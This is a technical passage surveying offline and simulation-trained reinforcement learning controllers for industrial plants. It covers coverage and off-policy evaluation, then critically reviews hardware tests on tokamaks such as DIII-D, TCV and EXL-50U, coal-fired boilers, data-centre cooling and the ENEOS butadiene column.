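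The final policy copies recorded actions with weights proportional to $\exp[\eta(Q-V)]$. With $\eta = 0.5$, it opens the damper by 15 points 25% of the time, compared with 5% for the operators. It gives the 40-point opening no weight. IQL can still overvalue actions that the operators tried only a few times, because the value of 14 may come from a handful of lucky readings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes $\tau = 0.7$ as a balance between exploiting the best recorded actions and guarding against this noise.

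MOPO and MOReL apply pessimism to a learned dynamics model. *DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes MOPO as MBPO with an uncertainty penalty, so the policy trains on the reward $r - \lambda u$ from the previous section. If the uncertainty $u$ is 1 for the 15-point opening and 8 for the 40-point opening, $\lambda = 1$ reduces their values to 13 and 12, so MOPO chooses the safer 15-point opening. With $\lambda = 0.5$ the values are 13.5 and 16, so it chooses the 40-point opening and trips the boiler. MOReL instead ends the simulated run with a fixed penalty when the models' predictions differ by more than a threshold. Both methods fail if the models agree on a wrong prediction, as the five models of reactor B did.

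A policy that performs well on average may still behave erratically. Fujimoto and Gu ran trained policies for ten episodes each on simulated running and hopping tasks. The worst episodes of the offline policies, including those trained with their own method, often fell far below the average, while policies trained online were much steadier. Results also depended on exactly when training stopped. Fujimoto and Gu suspect that states missing from the records cause the instability, and consider it a reason to question offline RL in safety-critical work.

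### What the records leave out

Coverage describes how well the records represent the states and actions that a new policy would produce. One common measure is

$$C = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\beta}(s,a)}$$

where $d^{\pi}$ and $d^{\beta}$ are the shares of time that the new policy and the recorded controller spend in each combination of state and action. If the new policy would use a combination twenty times as often as the operators did, $C$ is at least 20. If the operators never used it, $C$ is infinite.

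Variety in the recorded data can matter more than the quality of the recorded control. In Zhan and colleagues' tests on a simulated one-legged hopper, MOPO scored 892 when it learned from the records of a single half-trained policy, less than the 1,022 that those records averaged. When it learned from records of everything an agent had tried during training, it scored 2,177, although those records averaged only 471. Records from a plant that has run for years under one well-tuned controller resemble the first data set in having little variety.

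Operating records cover hazardous states worst, because operators work to avoid them. A year of readings at 30-second intervals contains about 1.05 million records. One ten-minute dangerous excursion in that year contributes 20 of them, all from a single response. If an interlock ended the excursion, the records do not show what a controller could have done.

Pessimism does not fill this gap, because the correction terms in TD3+BC and CQL are averages over recorded states. They discourage untried actions in familiar states but have no direct effect in unfamiliar ones. Kumar and colleagues note that training never queries the Q-function outside the recorded states, but that the policy may still reach such states once it is running. The policy's output there depends on weights fitted to other states. MOPO and MOReL simulate unfamiliar states, but MOPO trains the policy to avoid them and MOReL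 ends the run when the policy reaches one, so neither gives it much practice at recovering.

An emergency may also require an action that pessimism penalises. In normal operation, reactor B's cooling valve stays within about two points of its usual position. At a deviation of 10 °C, the temperature falls only if the valve opens by more than 8.3 points. Records of normal operation contain no evidence for such a move, so an offline policy that stays near past practice cannot supply the emergency response. That response has to come from a simulator, an operator or a separate protective system.

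Deliberately varying actions would improve coverage, but it can make pessimistic learning harder. In *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), CQL's performance on two simulated walking and running tasks fell as the share of random actions in expert records rose.

### Judging a policy before it runs

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new policy would perform from records that another controller produced. Importance sampling does this by reweighting past runs. If run $i$ earned a return $R_i$ over $T$ steps, the estimate from $n$ runs is

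$$\hat J(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i R_i, \qquad w_i = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\beta(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

where $\beta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability that the old controller would take the recorded action. A run that the new policy would be twice as likely to produce counts double. The estimate is correct on average if the old controller sometimes took every action that the new one would take.

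Multiplying the ratios makes the variance of the weights grow exponentially with the number of steps. If the old controller draws its valve command from a normal distribution, and the new policy shifts the mean by $\delta$ standard deviations but keeps the same spread, the average squared ratio is $e^{\delta^2}$ for one step and $e^{T\delta^2}$ for the product over $T$ steps. The variance of $w_i$ is therefore $e^{T\delta^2} - 1$. A few runs receive very large weights and the rest almost none, so $n$ runs provide roughly as much information as $n/e^{T\delta^2}$ runs of the new policy. The table gives the divisor $e^{T\delta^2}$ for five-minute steps.

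| Length of each run | Shift of 0.1 standard deviations | Shift of 0.2 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 1 day | 18 | 100,000 |
| 1 week | 570 million | $10^{35}$ |

Twenty months of records contain about 600 day-long runs. For the smaller shift, they provide about as much information as 34 days of direct testing, and for the larger shift, much less than one day. These figures apply to one valve. With 22 independent actions, each shifted by 0.1 standard deviations, the divisor for a day-long run exceeds $10^{27}$.

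Plant records often fail an even more basic requirement, that actions vary randomly with known probabilities. A PID loop always gives the same command for the same inputs and internal state, so its records contain no random variation to reweight. Operators' actions do vary, but nobody knows the probability of each action.

The alternatives avoid the product of ratios but have other weaknesses. Engineers can fit a Q-function to the new policy, replacing the maximum in the usual target with the value of the policy's own next action, but that action may be absent from the records. They can also run the policy in a learned model, but the model's errors affect the estimate. CQL's lower bound is useful in principle, but it holds only if $\alpha$ is large enough. Tuning has the same problem, since choosing $\lambda$, $\alpha$ or $\tau$ requires comparing policies that nobody has run on the plant.

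### Rotation control on the DIII-D tokamak

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped fusion device that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields and runs in pulses called shots. The task in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues, 2026) was to control how fast the plasma rotates at each point between its core and its edge, which affects stability and confinement. Operators normally control only the average rotation.

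The team used records of about 18,000 shots on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. They took about four seconds of data from each shot, at 20-millisecond intervals. All of it came from the flat-top phase, when the plasma is steady, so the policy was not trained on the ramp-up. The policy controlled microwave heating, gas injection, and the power and torque of the neutral beams, which fire fast particles into the plasma.

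Sonker and colleagues trained 25 recurrent neural networks on resampled versions of the records. They then trained a policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), drawing one network at random for each simulated shot, much as one draws a simulator in domain randomisation. They added noise to the observations but did not penalise uncertainty, because they expected disagreement between the networks to spread out the simulated states where data were scarce. They took targets from other shots in the same experimental session so that the targets would be achievable.

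The benchmark simulated three similar past shots, ten times each for every method. The error is the root-mean-square difference from the target profile.

| Method | Learns from | Error |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Learned models | 29.5 |
| EDAC | Records | 32.1 |
| MOBILE | Records and learned models | 33.0 |
| Imitation of past shots | Records | 36.5 |
| RAMBO | Records and learned models | 40.1 |
| MCQ | Records | 44.6 |
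| COMBO | Records and learned models | 51.5 |
| IQL | Records | 54.5 |
| BAMCTS | Records and learned models | 57.4 |
| TD3+BC | Records | 58.7 |
| CQL | Records | 80.8 |
| MOPO | Records and learned models | 84.6 |
| ROMBRL | Records and learned models | 91.4 |

Plain imitation learning beat nine of the twelve RL methods. Sonker and colleagues attribute the poor results to conservative penalties that made the policies too cautious, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because EDAC and MOBILE also penalise uncertainty and came within 12% of PPO.

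PPO was trained on the same 25 networks used to test it, except that the test averaged all 25 predictions at each step. Averaging removes errors that differ between networks but keeps those they share, so PPO could have learned to exploit the shared errors without lowering its score. Methods that learned only from the records could not do this. Training in the models did not guarantee success, as MOPO and ROMBRL show, but the ranking measures how well each method controls these networks and is weak evidence of how well it would control the tokamak.

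The team then ran the PPO policy on the hardware in shot 203022. It took control at 1.5 seconds and quickly adjusted the beam torque. When the target fell at 3 seconds, it slightly reduced the torque and sharply increased the gas, and the rotation fell. Sonker and colleagues do not think the gas alone could have caused this fall, and suggest that a transient may have left the plasma locked at a lower rotation. At 4.5 seconds the target moved close to the existing profile. The rotation near the core then jumped, and returned towards the target at about 5.2 seconds without any contribution from the controller. The team checked for two known kinds of instability and found no clear evidence of either.

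The profile also stayed at a steady offset from the target. One likely reason is that the networks learned from smooth profiles that software reconstructs after a shot, but the live policy received a much noisier real-time estimate. An attempt to train a model on the real-time signal failed because of the noise. The simulated plant also had no actuator delays, and the policy's inputs included the present error but not its sum over time, which a PID controller uses to remove a steady offset.

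The microwave sources and neutral beams had problems during the session, which Sonker and colleagues consider common on such a complex machine. The records also span more than a decade of upgrades, and repeating the commands from an old shot no longer reproduces it. The reference shot for the experiment was more than 41,000 shot numbers earlier. The policy tracked its targets noticeably better in a simulated repeat of the experiment that used the smooth profiles.

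The hardware test shows that a policy trained only on records and learned models can operate a tokamak's actuators and respond sensibly to a new target. But the test was a single shot, with no conventional controller for comparison and no overall error figure to compare with the simulated 29.5.

### Combustion in coal-fired power stations

DeepThermal advises operators on how to burn coal more efficiently. Zhan and colleagues deployed it at four Chinese power stations, where operators set around 100 valves, baffles and other controls. The team trained it on one to two years of records, leaving out older data because the equipment had changed. After merging related signals, they had 100 to 170 state variables and 30 to 50 actions for each unit, sampled every 20 to 30 seconds.

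The reward gives 80% of its weight to combustion efficiency and 20% to reducing nitrogen oxides. Limits on electrical load, furnace pressure and temperature enter as costs, and training seeks

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right] \le l$$

where $c_t$ is a weighted sum of the violations and $l$ is the permitted total. A multiplier on the cost rises when the policy exceeds $l$ and falls when it stays below. Su and colleagues point out that this type of training encourages compliance but cannot guarantee it, and that most limits in power systems must hold at every instant. Under a limit on the expected total, a policy can offset a brief pressure excursion with good behaviour at other times.

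The policy learned from real records and from steps simulated by a learned model of the boiler. To decide which simulated steps to trust, the algorithm adds small random changes to the model's inputs and discards steps where the prediction changes a lot. It then estimates how common each remaining state and action is in the records and reduces the reward for rare ones. The first check cannot catch wrong predictions that vary little or not at all with the inputs. The reward reduction depends on the records covering enough states and actions.

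In the live tests, operators followed the recommendations by hand. Each reported run lasted from one to about two hours, near a fixed load.

| Power station | Load | Largest rise in combustion efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Nanning | 270 MW | 0.52 points |
| Nanning | 290 MW | 0.31 points |
| Nanning | 310 MW | 0.48 points |
| Langfang | 200 MW | 0.65 points |
| Langfang | 250 MW | 0.56 points |
| Langfang | 300 MW | 0.51 points |

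Zhan and colleagues estimate that a 0.5% gain on a 600 MW unit would save more than 4,000 tons of coal a year. Other measurements support some real improvement. In the 200 MW test, for example, the exhaust gas temperature fell from 136.7 to 128.1 °C, so less heat escaped up the chimney.

The size of the lasting gain is much less certain, because each figure compares the highest efficiency during the test with the value at the start. Random variation alone makes such a difference positive. If efficiency readings fluctuated independently with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the highest of 60 would typically be 0.23 points above their average. The tests included no parallel period in which operators tried to improve efficiency without the advice, and the paper does not report how often operators rejected it. The paper describes operation as safe at all four stations, but operators remained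 in control throughout, so the tests show little about how the policy would behave alone.

### Cooling a working data centre

*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that published trials of learned cooling controllers have lagged behind the algorithms. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control* (2020), for instance, Le, Wang and colleagues trained their controller in models fitted to data from a physical testbed, then evaluated it on recorded traces. A later project led by Xianyuan Zhan of the DeepThermal team put an offline policy in direct control of a commercial data centre in China.

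Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, worked in two server rooms, each with 10 or 11 air-cooling units. They had records at five-minute intervals, covering 20 months for Room A and 15 for Room B. Conventional controllers had produced the data, so most of it covered a narrow range. The policy set each unit's fan speed and chilled-water valve. Its reward penalised valve opening and the cube of fan speed, since fan power rises with the cube. A further penalty grew as the cold-aisle temperature approached and passed 25 °C, but this limit was not a hard constraint on the policy's actions.

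The algorithm applies TD3+BC to a compressed representation of the room. A graph network links each temperature sensor to nearby sensors and cooling units, and learns one model that predicts forwards in time and another that predicts backwards. Training penalises actions for which the backward step fails to undo the forward one. Heat does not flow backwards in a real room, so this penalty is best understood as a check on the model's consistency. Policies trained without the penalty used more cooling energy on a small physical testbed.

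Zhan and colleagues evaluated policies offline and inspected their proposed actions before choosing which to deploy. The data centre's operator first let the policies control four cooling units per room, then six, then all of them, with PID loops running any remaining units. The 2024 tests totalled more than 2,000 hours. The cooling units used 14–21% less energy per unit of server energy than under PID control, and the cold aisles stayed below their temperature limit.

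The headline saving covers the fans and other equipment inside the cooling units, but not the chillers and towers that supply their cold water. The policy tended to slow the fans and open the water valves a little further, which could move some of the load upstream. Water temperature and pump frequency stayed steady when the policy took over, which is some evidence against this, but the paper gives no energy figures for the chillers. The cooling units used only 4–6% as much electricity as the servers, so the largest savings came to about 1% of server electricity.

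In the longest comparison, the policy controlled four units in Room B for 14 days, followed by 14 days of PID control. The policy was more efficient at every recorded server load. The largest savings came from tests in which it controlled every unit, which lasted one day in Room A and just over two days in Room B. The main table compares those autumn tests with PID data from May.

The team ran no other learned method in the production rooms because it could not be sure that any would be safe. It ran each method on the testbed, which had 22 servers and one cooling unit, for six hours at each of three loads, with a stricter limit of 22 °C. CQL saved energy but performed poorly on temperature safety, while the team's own method had no violations. CQL estimates reward conservatively, but this does not ensure safe temperatures. Global Data Solutions, a company with which several co-authors are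 affiliated, partly funded the work and supported the live experiments.

The policy adapted well when the load on one server rack fell and rose sharply. However, the system averages each command with the previous four, so a sudden change in the policy's output takes 20 minutes to reach the equipment in full. The published tests do not include a failed cooling unit, a faulty sensor or a loss of chilled water. If violations occur independently at a constant rate, 2,000 hours without one is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average of one every 28 days.

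## Tests on fusion devices

The DIII-D rotation policy in the previous section ran for a single shot. Other groups have let learned controllers drive a tokamak's magnets, and their tests are the best-documented evidence of how simulation-trained policies behave on a real plant. Tokamaks suit such tests because physicists already had detailed simulators, and because the plasma is unstable on a scale of milliseconds, which makes even a brief test demanding. Shots are short, and a conventional controller can start one and hand over the plasma partway through. Teams also publish shot numbers and measured traces, so readers can compare a policy's simulated and real performance.

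The instability comes from the plasma's shape. Operators stretch the plasma vertically because this improves confinement, but the field that stretches it also makes its vertical position unstable. Once the plasma drifts up or down, magnetic forces push it further the same way. Without control, a small displacement $z_0$ grows as

$$z(t) = z_0\, e^{\gamma t}$$

where $\gamma$ is the growth rate. Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV*, penalised plans in which $\gamma$ was likely to exceed 750 per second. At that rate a displacement doubles in 0.9 milliseconds, and 1 mm becomes 5 cm in about 5 milliseconds.

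If the controller fails to hold the plasma in position, the plasma drifts into the wall in a vertical displacement event. This is one cause of a disruption, a sudden loss of confinement that sends the plasma's heat into the walls and puts large electromagnetic forces on the vessel. The risk of disruption can change sharply with operating conditions. Wang and colleagues report that raising the plasma current at the Joint European Torus from 3 to 3.5 million amperes increased the share of shots that disrupted from about 20% to about 50%.

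### Magnetic control on TCV

TCV (Tokamak à Configuration Variable) is a research tokamak in Lausanne that can produce plasmas of many shapes. Engineers normally calculate its coil currents in advance, then add separate feedback loops for the plasma's current, position and shape. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave and colleagues (2022) replaced all of these with one neural network. It received 92 magnetic and electrical measurements and the desired plasma configuration, and set the voltages of 19 control coils 10,000 times a second. The network controlled highly elongated plasmas and held two separate plasmas in the vessel at once.

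Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, kept the same basic design and tried to make it more accurate and faster to train. They trained the policy in FGE, a simulator that calculates the plasma's equilibrium together with the currents in the coils and vessel. For domain randomisation, they drew new values in every episode for the plasma's resistivity, its pressure and the twist of the magnetic field at its centre.

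FGE took about two seconds to compute each 0.1-millisecond step, so simulating one second of plasma took more than five hours on one processor core. Training took days or weeks, even with 1,000 copies of the simulator running in parallel.

Much of that time was spent reaching the difficult part of the shot. In one task, the policy had to stretch and move the plasma before it could practise forming an X-point, a place where the magnetic field in the plasma's cross-section is zero. Tracey and colleagues divided the shot into three chunks and started some simulators at the beginning of each. This cut the time to reach a reward of 96 out of 100 from about 40 hours to 10. The starting states did not exactly match the ends of the preceding chunks, so a policy could have learned to make abrupt coil movements at the joins. To prevent this, some simulators ran the complete shot. A test on TCV showed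 no visible effect of the joins.

### Removing a steady offset

The 2022 policies tended to hold the plasma current slightly off target. Their commands depended only on the latest inputs, so they responded the same way to a brief error and to one that had lasted half a second.

A simple example shows why this leaves an offset. Let $e_t$ be the shortfall in plasma current, in thousands of amperes (kA), and $u_t$ the correction that the controller adds. Suppose the real plasma has a higher resistance than the simulated one and loses an extra 0.5 kA per step:

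$$e_{t+1} = 0.9\,e_t - u_t + 0.5$$

The rule $u_t = 0.4\,e_t$ removes any shortfall in the simulator, where the extra loss is zero. On the real plasma, it settles at a shortfall of 1 kA, because offsetting the extra loss requires a constant correction, which the rule produces only while an error remains.

Integral action, the part of a PID controller that responds to the sum of past errors, solves this problem. With $u_t = 0.4\,e_t + 0.1\sum e_i$, the sum keeps growing while any shortfall remains, so the current can settle only at its target. The sum also grows while a coil is at its voltage limit, which then causes an overshoot. To prevent this, engineers commonly stop adding to the sum while the coil is at its limit.

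Tracey and colleagues gave their policy the average error since the start of control instead of the sum, because the average stays within a convenient numerical range. The average also has a weaker effect, because a constant error of 1 kA gives an average of 1 kA however long it lasts, while the sum keeps growing. In the example, adding half the average to the original rule would only halve the offset, to 0.5 kA. A neural network can learn to respond more strongly than this, and in simulation the extra input considerably reduced the bias in plasma current but slightly increased the shape errors. A network with memory could have learned to add up the errors itself, but Tracey and colleagues thought it was more likely to overfit the simulator. They did not report a TCV shot that tested the averaged error separately.

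### Simulated and measured errors on TCV

The TCV shots tested the faster training and a stricter reward that kept rising as small errors shrank. The table compares typical (root-mean-square) errors in the simulator and on the device. Each measured value comes from one shot.

| Task and policy | Simulated error | Measured error |
|---|---|---|
| Plasma boundary, earlier policy | 0.69 cm | 1.21 cm |
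| Plasma boundary, updated training | 0.35 cm | 0.70 cm |
| Plasma boundary, stricter reward | 0.18 cm | 0.86 cm |
| X-points, earlier policy | 3.46 cm | 3.66 cm |
| X-points, stricter reward | 0.27 cm | 1.74 cm |

On the boundary task, the stricter reward halved the simulated error, but the error measured on the device was 24% higher. Tracey and colleagues suggest that the plasma's resistivity was near the edge of the training range during that shot, and that the more finely tuned policy may have performed worse there. The error was small at first and grew with time, which fits this explanation. But each policy was tested in only one shot, so ordinary variation between shots could also explain the 0.16 cm difference. Tracey and colleagues conclude that reducing the simulated error further would bring little benefit on this task until the simulator matches the device better.

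The X-point task used a snowflake plasma, in which two X-points lie close together. The policy with the stricter reward brought them from 34 cm apart to 6.7 cm. Vertical oscillations then grew, and the plasma disrupted 0.58 seconds after the policy took over. The measured error of 1.74 cm covers only the time before the policy lost control, so it shows more accurate positioning of the X-points but not more reliable control of the plasma.

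### Shape control on DIII-D

Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) report the first use of deep RL for magnetic control on DIII-D. Their policies replaced the standard shape controller, which first reconstructs the plasma boundary from magnetic measurements. The policies instead read the measurements directly and sent commands to 18 shaping coils every 0.25 milliseconds. They took over near the end of shots so that the tests would not disturb other experiments.

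The team trained the policies in NSFsim, which calculates the plasma's magnetic equilibrium and the movement of heat and particles through it. They also modelled the electronics that convert commands into coil voltages. During training, a second network, the critic, received the exact plasma shape and noise-free measurements, which roughly doubled the speed of learning. The policy never received this information, so it could run on the device without it. Training one controller took less than a day on 512 processor threads.

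The team built two series of controllers, which differed in how the simulator treated plasma temperature. For the first, RL24, each episode began with randomly chosen temperatures, and the plasma then cooled because the simulator included no external heating. For the second, RL25, the team took measured temperature and density profiles, multiplied them by a random factor of up to four, and held them constant throughout the episode. Both series trained on hot and cold plasmas, but only RL25 had to control a hot plasma for a whole episode.

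On the device, an RL24 controller ran for three seconds, although its training episodes had lasted at most one second. It kept the centre of the plasma on target, even after operators switched off a separate fast stabiliser. But the shot used more heating than the reference shot, and the outer boundary moved significantly closer to the wall. A hotter plasma has higher pressure and tends to expand outwards. The controller's total coil current was also 15% lower, which allowed the plasma volume to increase. In another shot, an RL24 controller trained on lightly heated plasma had larger errors while the heating was on, and these disappeared when the heating was switched off.

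The RL25 controllers held the boundary within about 1.5 cm of its target and the centre within 1 cm. Changes in heating and injections of frozen fuel pellets had no visible effect on the plasma's centre. The X-point's height was still wrong by about 4 cm in most cases, while its horizontal error was only 0.4 cm. The errors clustered around a typical value. Subbotin and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the simulator and the device. The X-point is sensitive to the distribution of current near the plasma's edge, which their training did not control.

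The improvement supports the choice of constant profiles, but the training data and test conditions also changed. The RL25 controllers learned from 2,230 plasma states from 14 discharges, while one RL24 controller learned from 119 states from five discharges and the other from 1,898 states from nine. The RL25 controllers also ran in a later session, with a different reference shot. The error statistics cover only the last 100 milliseconds of control in each of 11 shots, so they describe settled operation and exclude the handover.

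For a process plant, the equivalent choice is whether a disturbance fades or persists during training. A reactor simulator might start with extra heat that drains away after a few minutes, or keep adding extra heat throughout the episode. Both versions could start at the same temperatures, but only the second would train a policy to handle a lasting overload.

### Vertical position on EXL-50U

EXL-50U, run by the Chinese company ENN, is a spherical tokamak, a compact design with a narrow central column. In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave RL a much narrower task than the TCV and DIII-D teams did. The policy received the plasma's height $Z_t$ and set the voltage of the coil that corrects it. Its reward at each step was the reduction in error, $|Z_{t-1}| - |Z_t|$.

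The team built a simulator for individual past shots, using linear equations that were replaced every 10 milliseconds to follow the measured plasma. The team checked the simulator by running it with the same PID controller as in the experiment. On one shot, the simulated plasma made large excursions or escaped control, although the real plasma had only oscillated. The simulation matched the real behaviour after the team multiplied the simulated height by 2.3 and added noise that was correlated over time. Another shot needed a factor of 2.6 and a different noise level.

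These corrections weaken the agreement as validation, because the team chose them for the same shots it used to check the simulator. A factor of 2.3 also more than doubles the controller's response to a given displacement, which can determine whether the simulated plasma stays stable. Nobody could know the right factor before a new shot.

The team then compared controllers in simulation. It designed or trained the learned and model-based controllers on one shot and tested them on another, where each had to raise the plasma by 50 mm, hold it and bring it back. One of the controllers was a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), the standard design for the linear plants with quadratic costs described in the section on domain randomisation. The tracking error in the table is the absolute error summed over time, with later errors weighted more heavily.

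| Controller | Tracking error ($10^{-5}$ m·s²) | Typical coil voltage (V) |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 6.7 | 35.7 |
| LQR | 96.1 | 37.7 |
| LQR with integral action | 9.2 | 36.8 |
| RL | 14.1 | 24.4 |
| RL with integral action | 3.1 | 30.3 |

The LQR controller kept a large offset on the new shot and never stayed within 5 mm of its target for 20 milliseconds. Adding integral action cut its tracking error by about 90%. The PID controller, which already had an integral term, beat RL until RL was given one too. Much of the apparent difference between the algorithms therefore came from whether they included integral action, a standard component.

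On the real device, RL controlled the plasma's vertical position in more than ten discharges, and the plasma stayed stable under its control. Xing and colleagues evaluated seven of them by comparing 100 milliseconds of PID control with the next 100 milliseconds of RL control. Average errors were typically 1–5 mm for both. RL used less voltage in every discharge, even though its reward did not penalise voltage. However, PID always ran first, so changes in the plasma during the discharge could have affected the comparison.

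The scored windows covered the period when the plasma current was nearly constant. In one published trace, RL stayed in control for another 100 milliseconds while the current fell, and the plasma drifted from its target with growing oscillations. After control returned to the standard system, the plasma made large vertical movements, which Xing and colleagues exclude from the result because they occurred outside the test window.

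In an earlier run of 251 discharges on the device, 95 (38%) disrupted. Vertical displacement events caused 77% of those disruptions, so about 29% of all discharges ended in such an event. The RL tests were too short to show whether the policy would reduce that rate. If each discharge lasted 0.8 seconds and these events were equally likely at any time, the existing controller would complete ten 0.2-second windows without one about half the time.

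### Planning the ramp-down at TCV

At the end of a shot, operators have to reduce the plasma current and heating without causing a disruption. This ramp-down is hard to simulate because many properties of the plasma change at once. Wang and colleagues therefore used RL to plan it before the shot. The policy's only input was time, so it produced a fixed schedule for the plasma current, shape and heating. TCV's conventional controllers followed this schedule, and no RL policy ran during the shot.

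The team trained in a model that combined energy and particle balances with neural networks. For example, the stored energy $W$ followed

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = -\frac{W}{\tau_E} + P_{\text{heating}} - P_{\text{radiated}}$$

where $\tau_E$ is the time over which the plasma loses its energy. A standard type of formula supplied most of $\tau_E$, and a network could adjust it by at most 25%. This structure allowed the team to train the model on 311 past ramp-downs, although only five shots in the data set came close to the high-performance conditions of the experiment. The model could simulate about 10,000 ramp-downs a second on one graphics processor.

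The reward encouraged a fast ramp-down and penalised crossing limits linked to disruptions, such as those on density and vertical growth rate. The penalty applied when more than 5% of the simulated plasmas broke a limit. Training varied the starting state, the heat losses and other uncertain quantities, as in domain randomisation.

The experiment used nine shots, and the early ones exposed problems outside the plasma model. In the first, the plasma reached its targets for low current and energy before disrupting, but its horizontal position and shape followed the plan poorly. The team traced the fault to an old term in the control software that was proportional to $1/I_p^2$, where $I_p$ is the plasma current. This term grows twelvefold as the current falls from 140 to 40 kA. The team used two more shots to find and correct the fault. The training model did not include this software, so improving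 the plasma equations would not have revealed the problem.

The next shot ended in a vertical displacement event. A small error in the gap between the plasma and the inner wall had increased the vertical growth rate about tenfold. The team added random gap errors to training, and RL produced a plan that shrank the plasma less and kept it closer to the outer wall, where currents in the metal help slow vertical movement. A later shot had similar gap errors but almost no change in growth rate. With no gap error, the old plan was more stable than the new one.

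The last five shots all ended at low current and stored energy. Two of them started at 170 kA, 20% above the earlier shots, in conditions for which the team had no ramp-down data. One of these lost some of its heating and began with an instability that the model did not include, but still ended successfully. The plasma ended with significantly less stored energy than in five earlier high-performance shots. The reduction in final current was statistically significant only when the two debugging shots were left out. Wang and colleagues urge caution because the sample is small and the machine's condition changes over time.

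They also note that the RL schedules were fairly simple, and that a human expert with the same simulator might have found similar ones. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the fast model. A fixed schedule is easier to check than a policy, because engineers can inspect every planned value before the shot. However, it cannot respond if the heating fails partway through.

### Tearing modes and newer work

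The unexpected instability in that shot was a tearing mode, in which magnetic field lines break and reconnect to form islands that let heat escape. Tearing modes can lead to disruptions. In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, Seo and colleagues (2024) applied real-time RL to this problem on DIII-D. Success is harder to measure here than in shape control, because a shot without a tearing mode might not have developed one without the controller either. Estimating the benefit requires enough comparable shots without the learned controller to average out natural variation.

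More recent work extends RL to the start of the shot. In *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to raise the current and form two X-points in a simulation of EAST, a Chinese tokamak. They point out that most earlier policies either controlled a plasma that already had its target configuration or planned a schedule in advance. The policy has not run on EAST itself.

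Adishchev and colleagues tested the policy on 1,024 combinations of targets. It formed the required configuration in 86% of them and held it to the end of the 1.2-second episode in 58%. It held the configuration to the end in nearly three-quarters of cases with target currents of 200–300 kA, but in only 28% with 300–350 kA. The researchers believe some of the failed combinations may be impossible without external heating, so part of the failure rate may reflect the targets and not the policy. Showing where failures concentrate takes more trials than a device limited to a few shots can provide, but a simulator can supply them.

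The table lists the hardware results. Most of the tests lasted seconds or less, so their failure-free periods give only limited evidence about rare failures.

| Device and task | Training source | Shots | Time under RL control | Error | Failures or problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCV, plasma boundary | FGE simulator | 3 | 1 s each | 0.70–1.21 cm | None reported |
| TCV, snowflake | FGE simulator | 2 | 0.58 s in the later shot | X-points 3.66 cm, then 1.74 cm | Disruption in the later shot |
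| DIII-D, shape (RL24) | NSFsim, cooling plasma | At least 3 | 0.5 s and 3 s in two of them | Below 2 cm at low pressure, larger at high pressure | Outer boundary moved towards the wall |
| DIII-D, shape (RL25) | NSFsim, constant profiles | 11 scored | Last 0.1 s of each scored | Boundary about 1.5 cm, X-point height about 4 cm | None reported |
| EXL-50U, vertical position | Linear model rebuilt from a past shot | More than 10, of which 7 scored | 0.2 s in the published trace, 0.1 s scored per shot | Typically 1–5 mm | Poorer control as the current fell |
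| TCV, ramp-down | Model learned from 311 past shots | 9 | None, as RL only planned the schedule | No single figure | One vertical displacement event, two shots spent on a software fault |

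## Tests in chemical, gas, cooling and power plants

Process plants run for months between shutdowns, whereas fusion shots end within seconds, so tests in these plants can show whether a learned controller keeps working as the weather, feedstock and equipment change. The results are harder to check because much of the evidence comes from companies that sell or use the controllers and publish few measurements.

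### The ENEOS butadiene column

ENEOS Materials makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, at its plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. A distillation column there uses steam and waste heat from other processes to separate the butadiene from substances with similar boiling points. The supply of waste heat varies, and rain or a change in air temperature can upset the column, according to Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*.

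Operators had to use as much waste heat as possible while keeping the liquid level steady, because swings in the level can reduce purity. Engineers had tried to automate the task with PID loops and with advanced process control, which uses a process model to adjust the PID setpoints. Neither method worked well enough, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

The fullest recent account is Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a 2026 article sponsored by Yokogawa, the Japanese control-system supplier that developed the learned controller. It reports a talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, at Yokogawa's user conference. Sakura said the company looked for a process that still needed frequent manual adjustment and had a clear objective and useful data, and that it did not want to replace PID or advanced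 control where they already worked.

Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the algorithm, factorial kernel dynamic policy programming (FKDPP), in 2018. "Factorial" means the policy chooses each actuator's move separately. Ten valves with five possible moves each have almost 10 million combinations, but a factorial policy needs to score only 50 moves. The algorithm also penalises large changes between one version of the policy and the next, which makes learning steadier.

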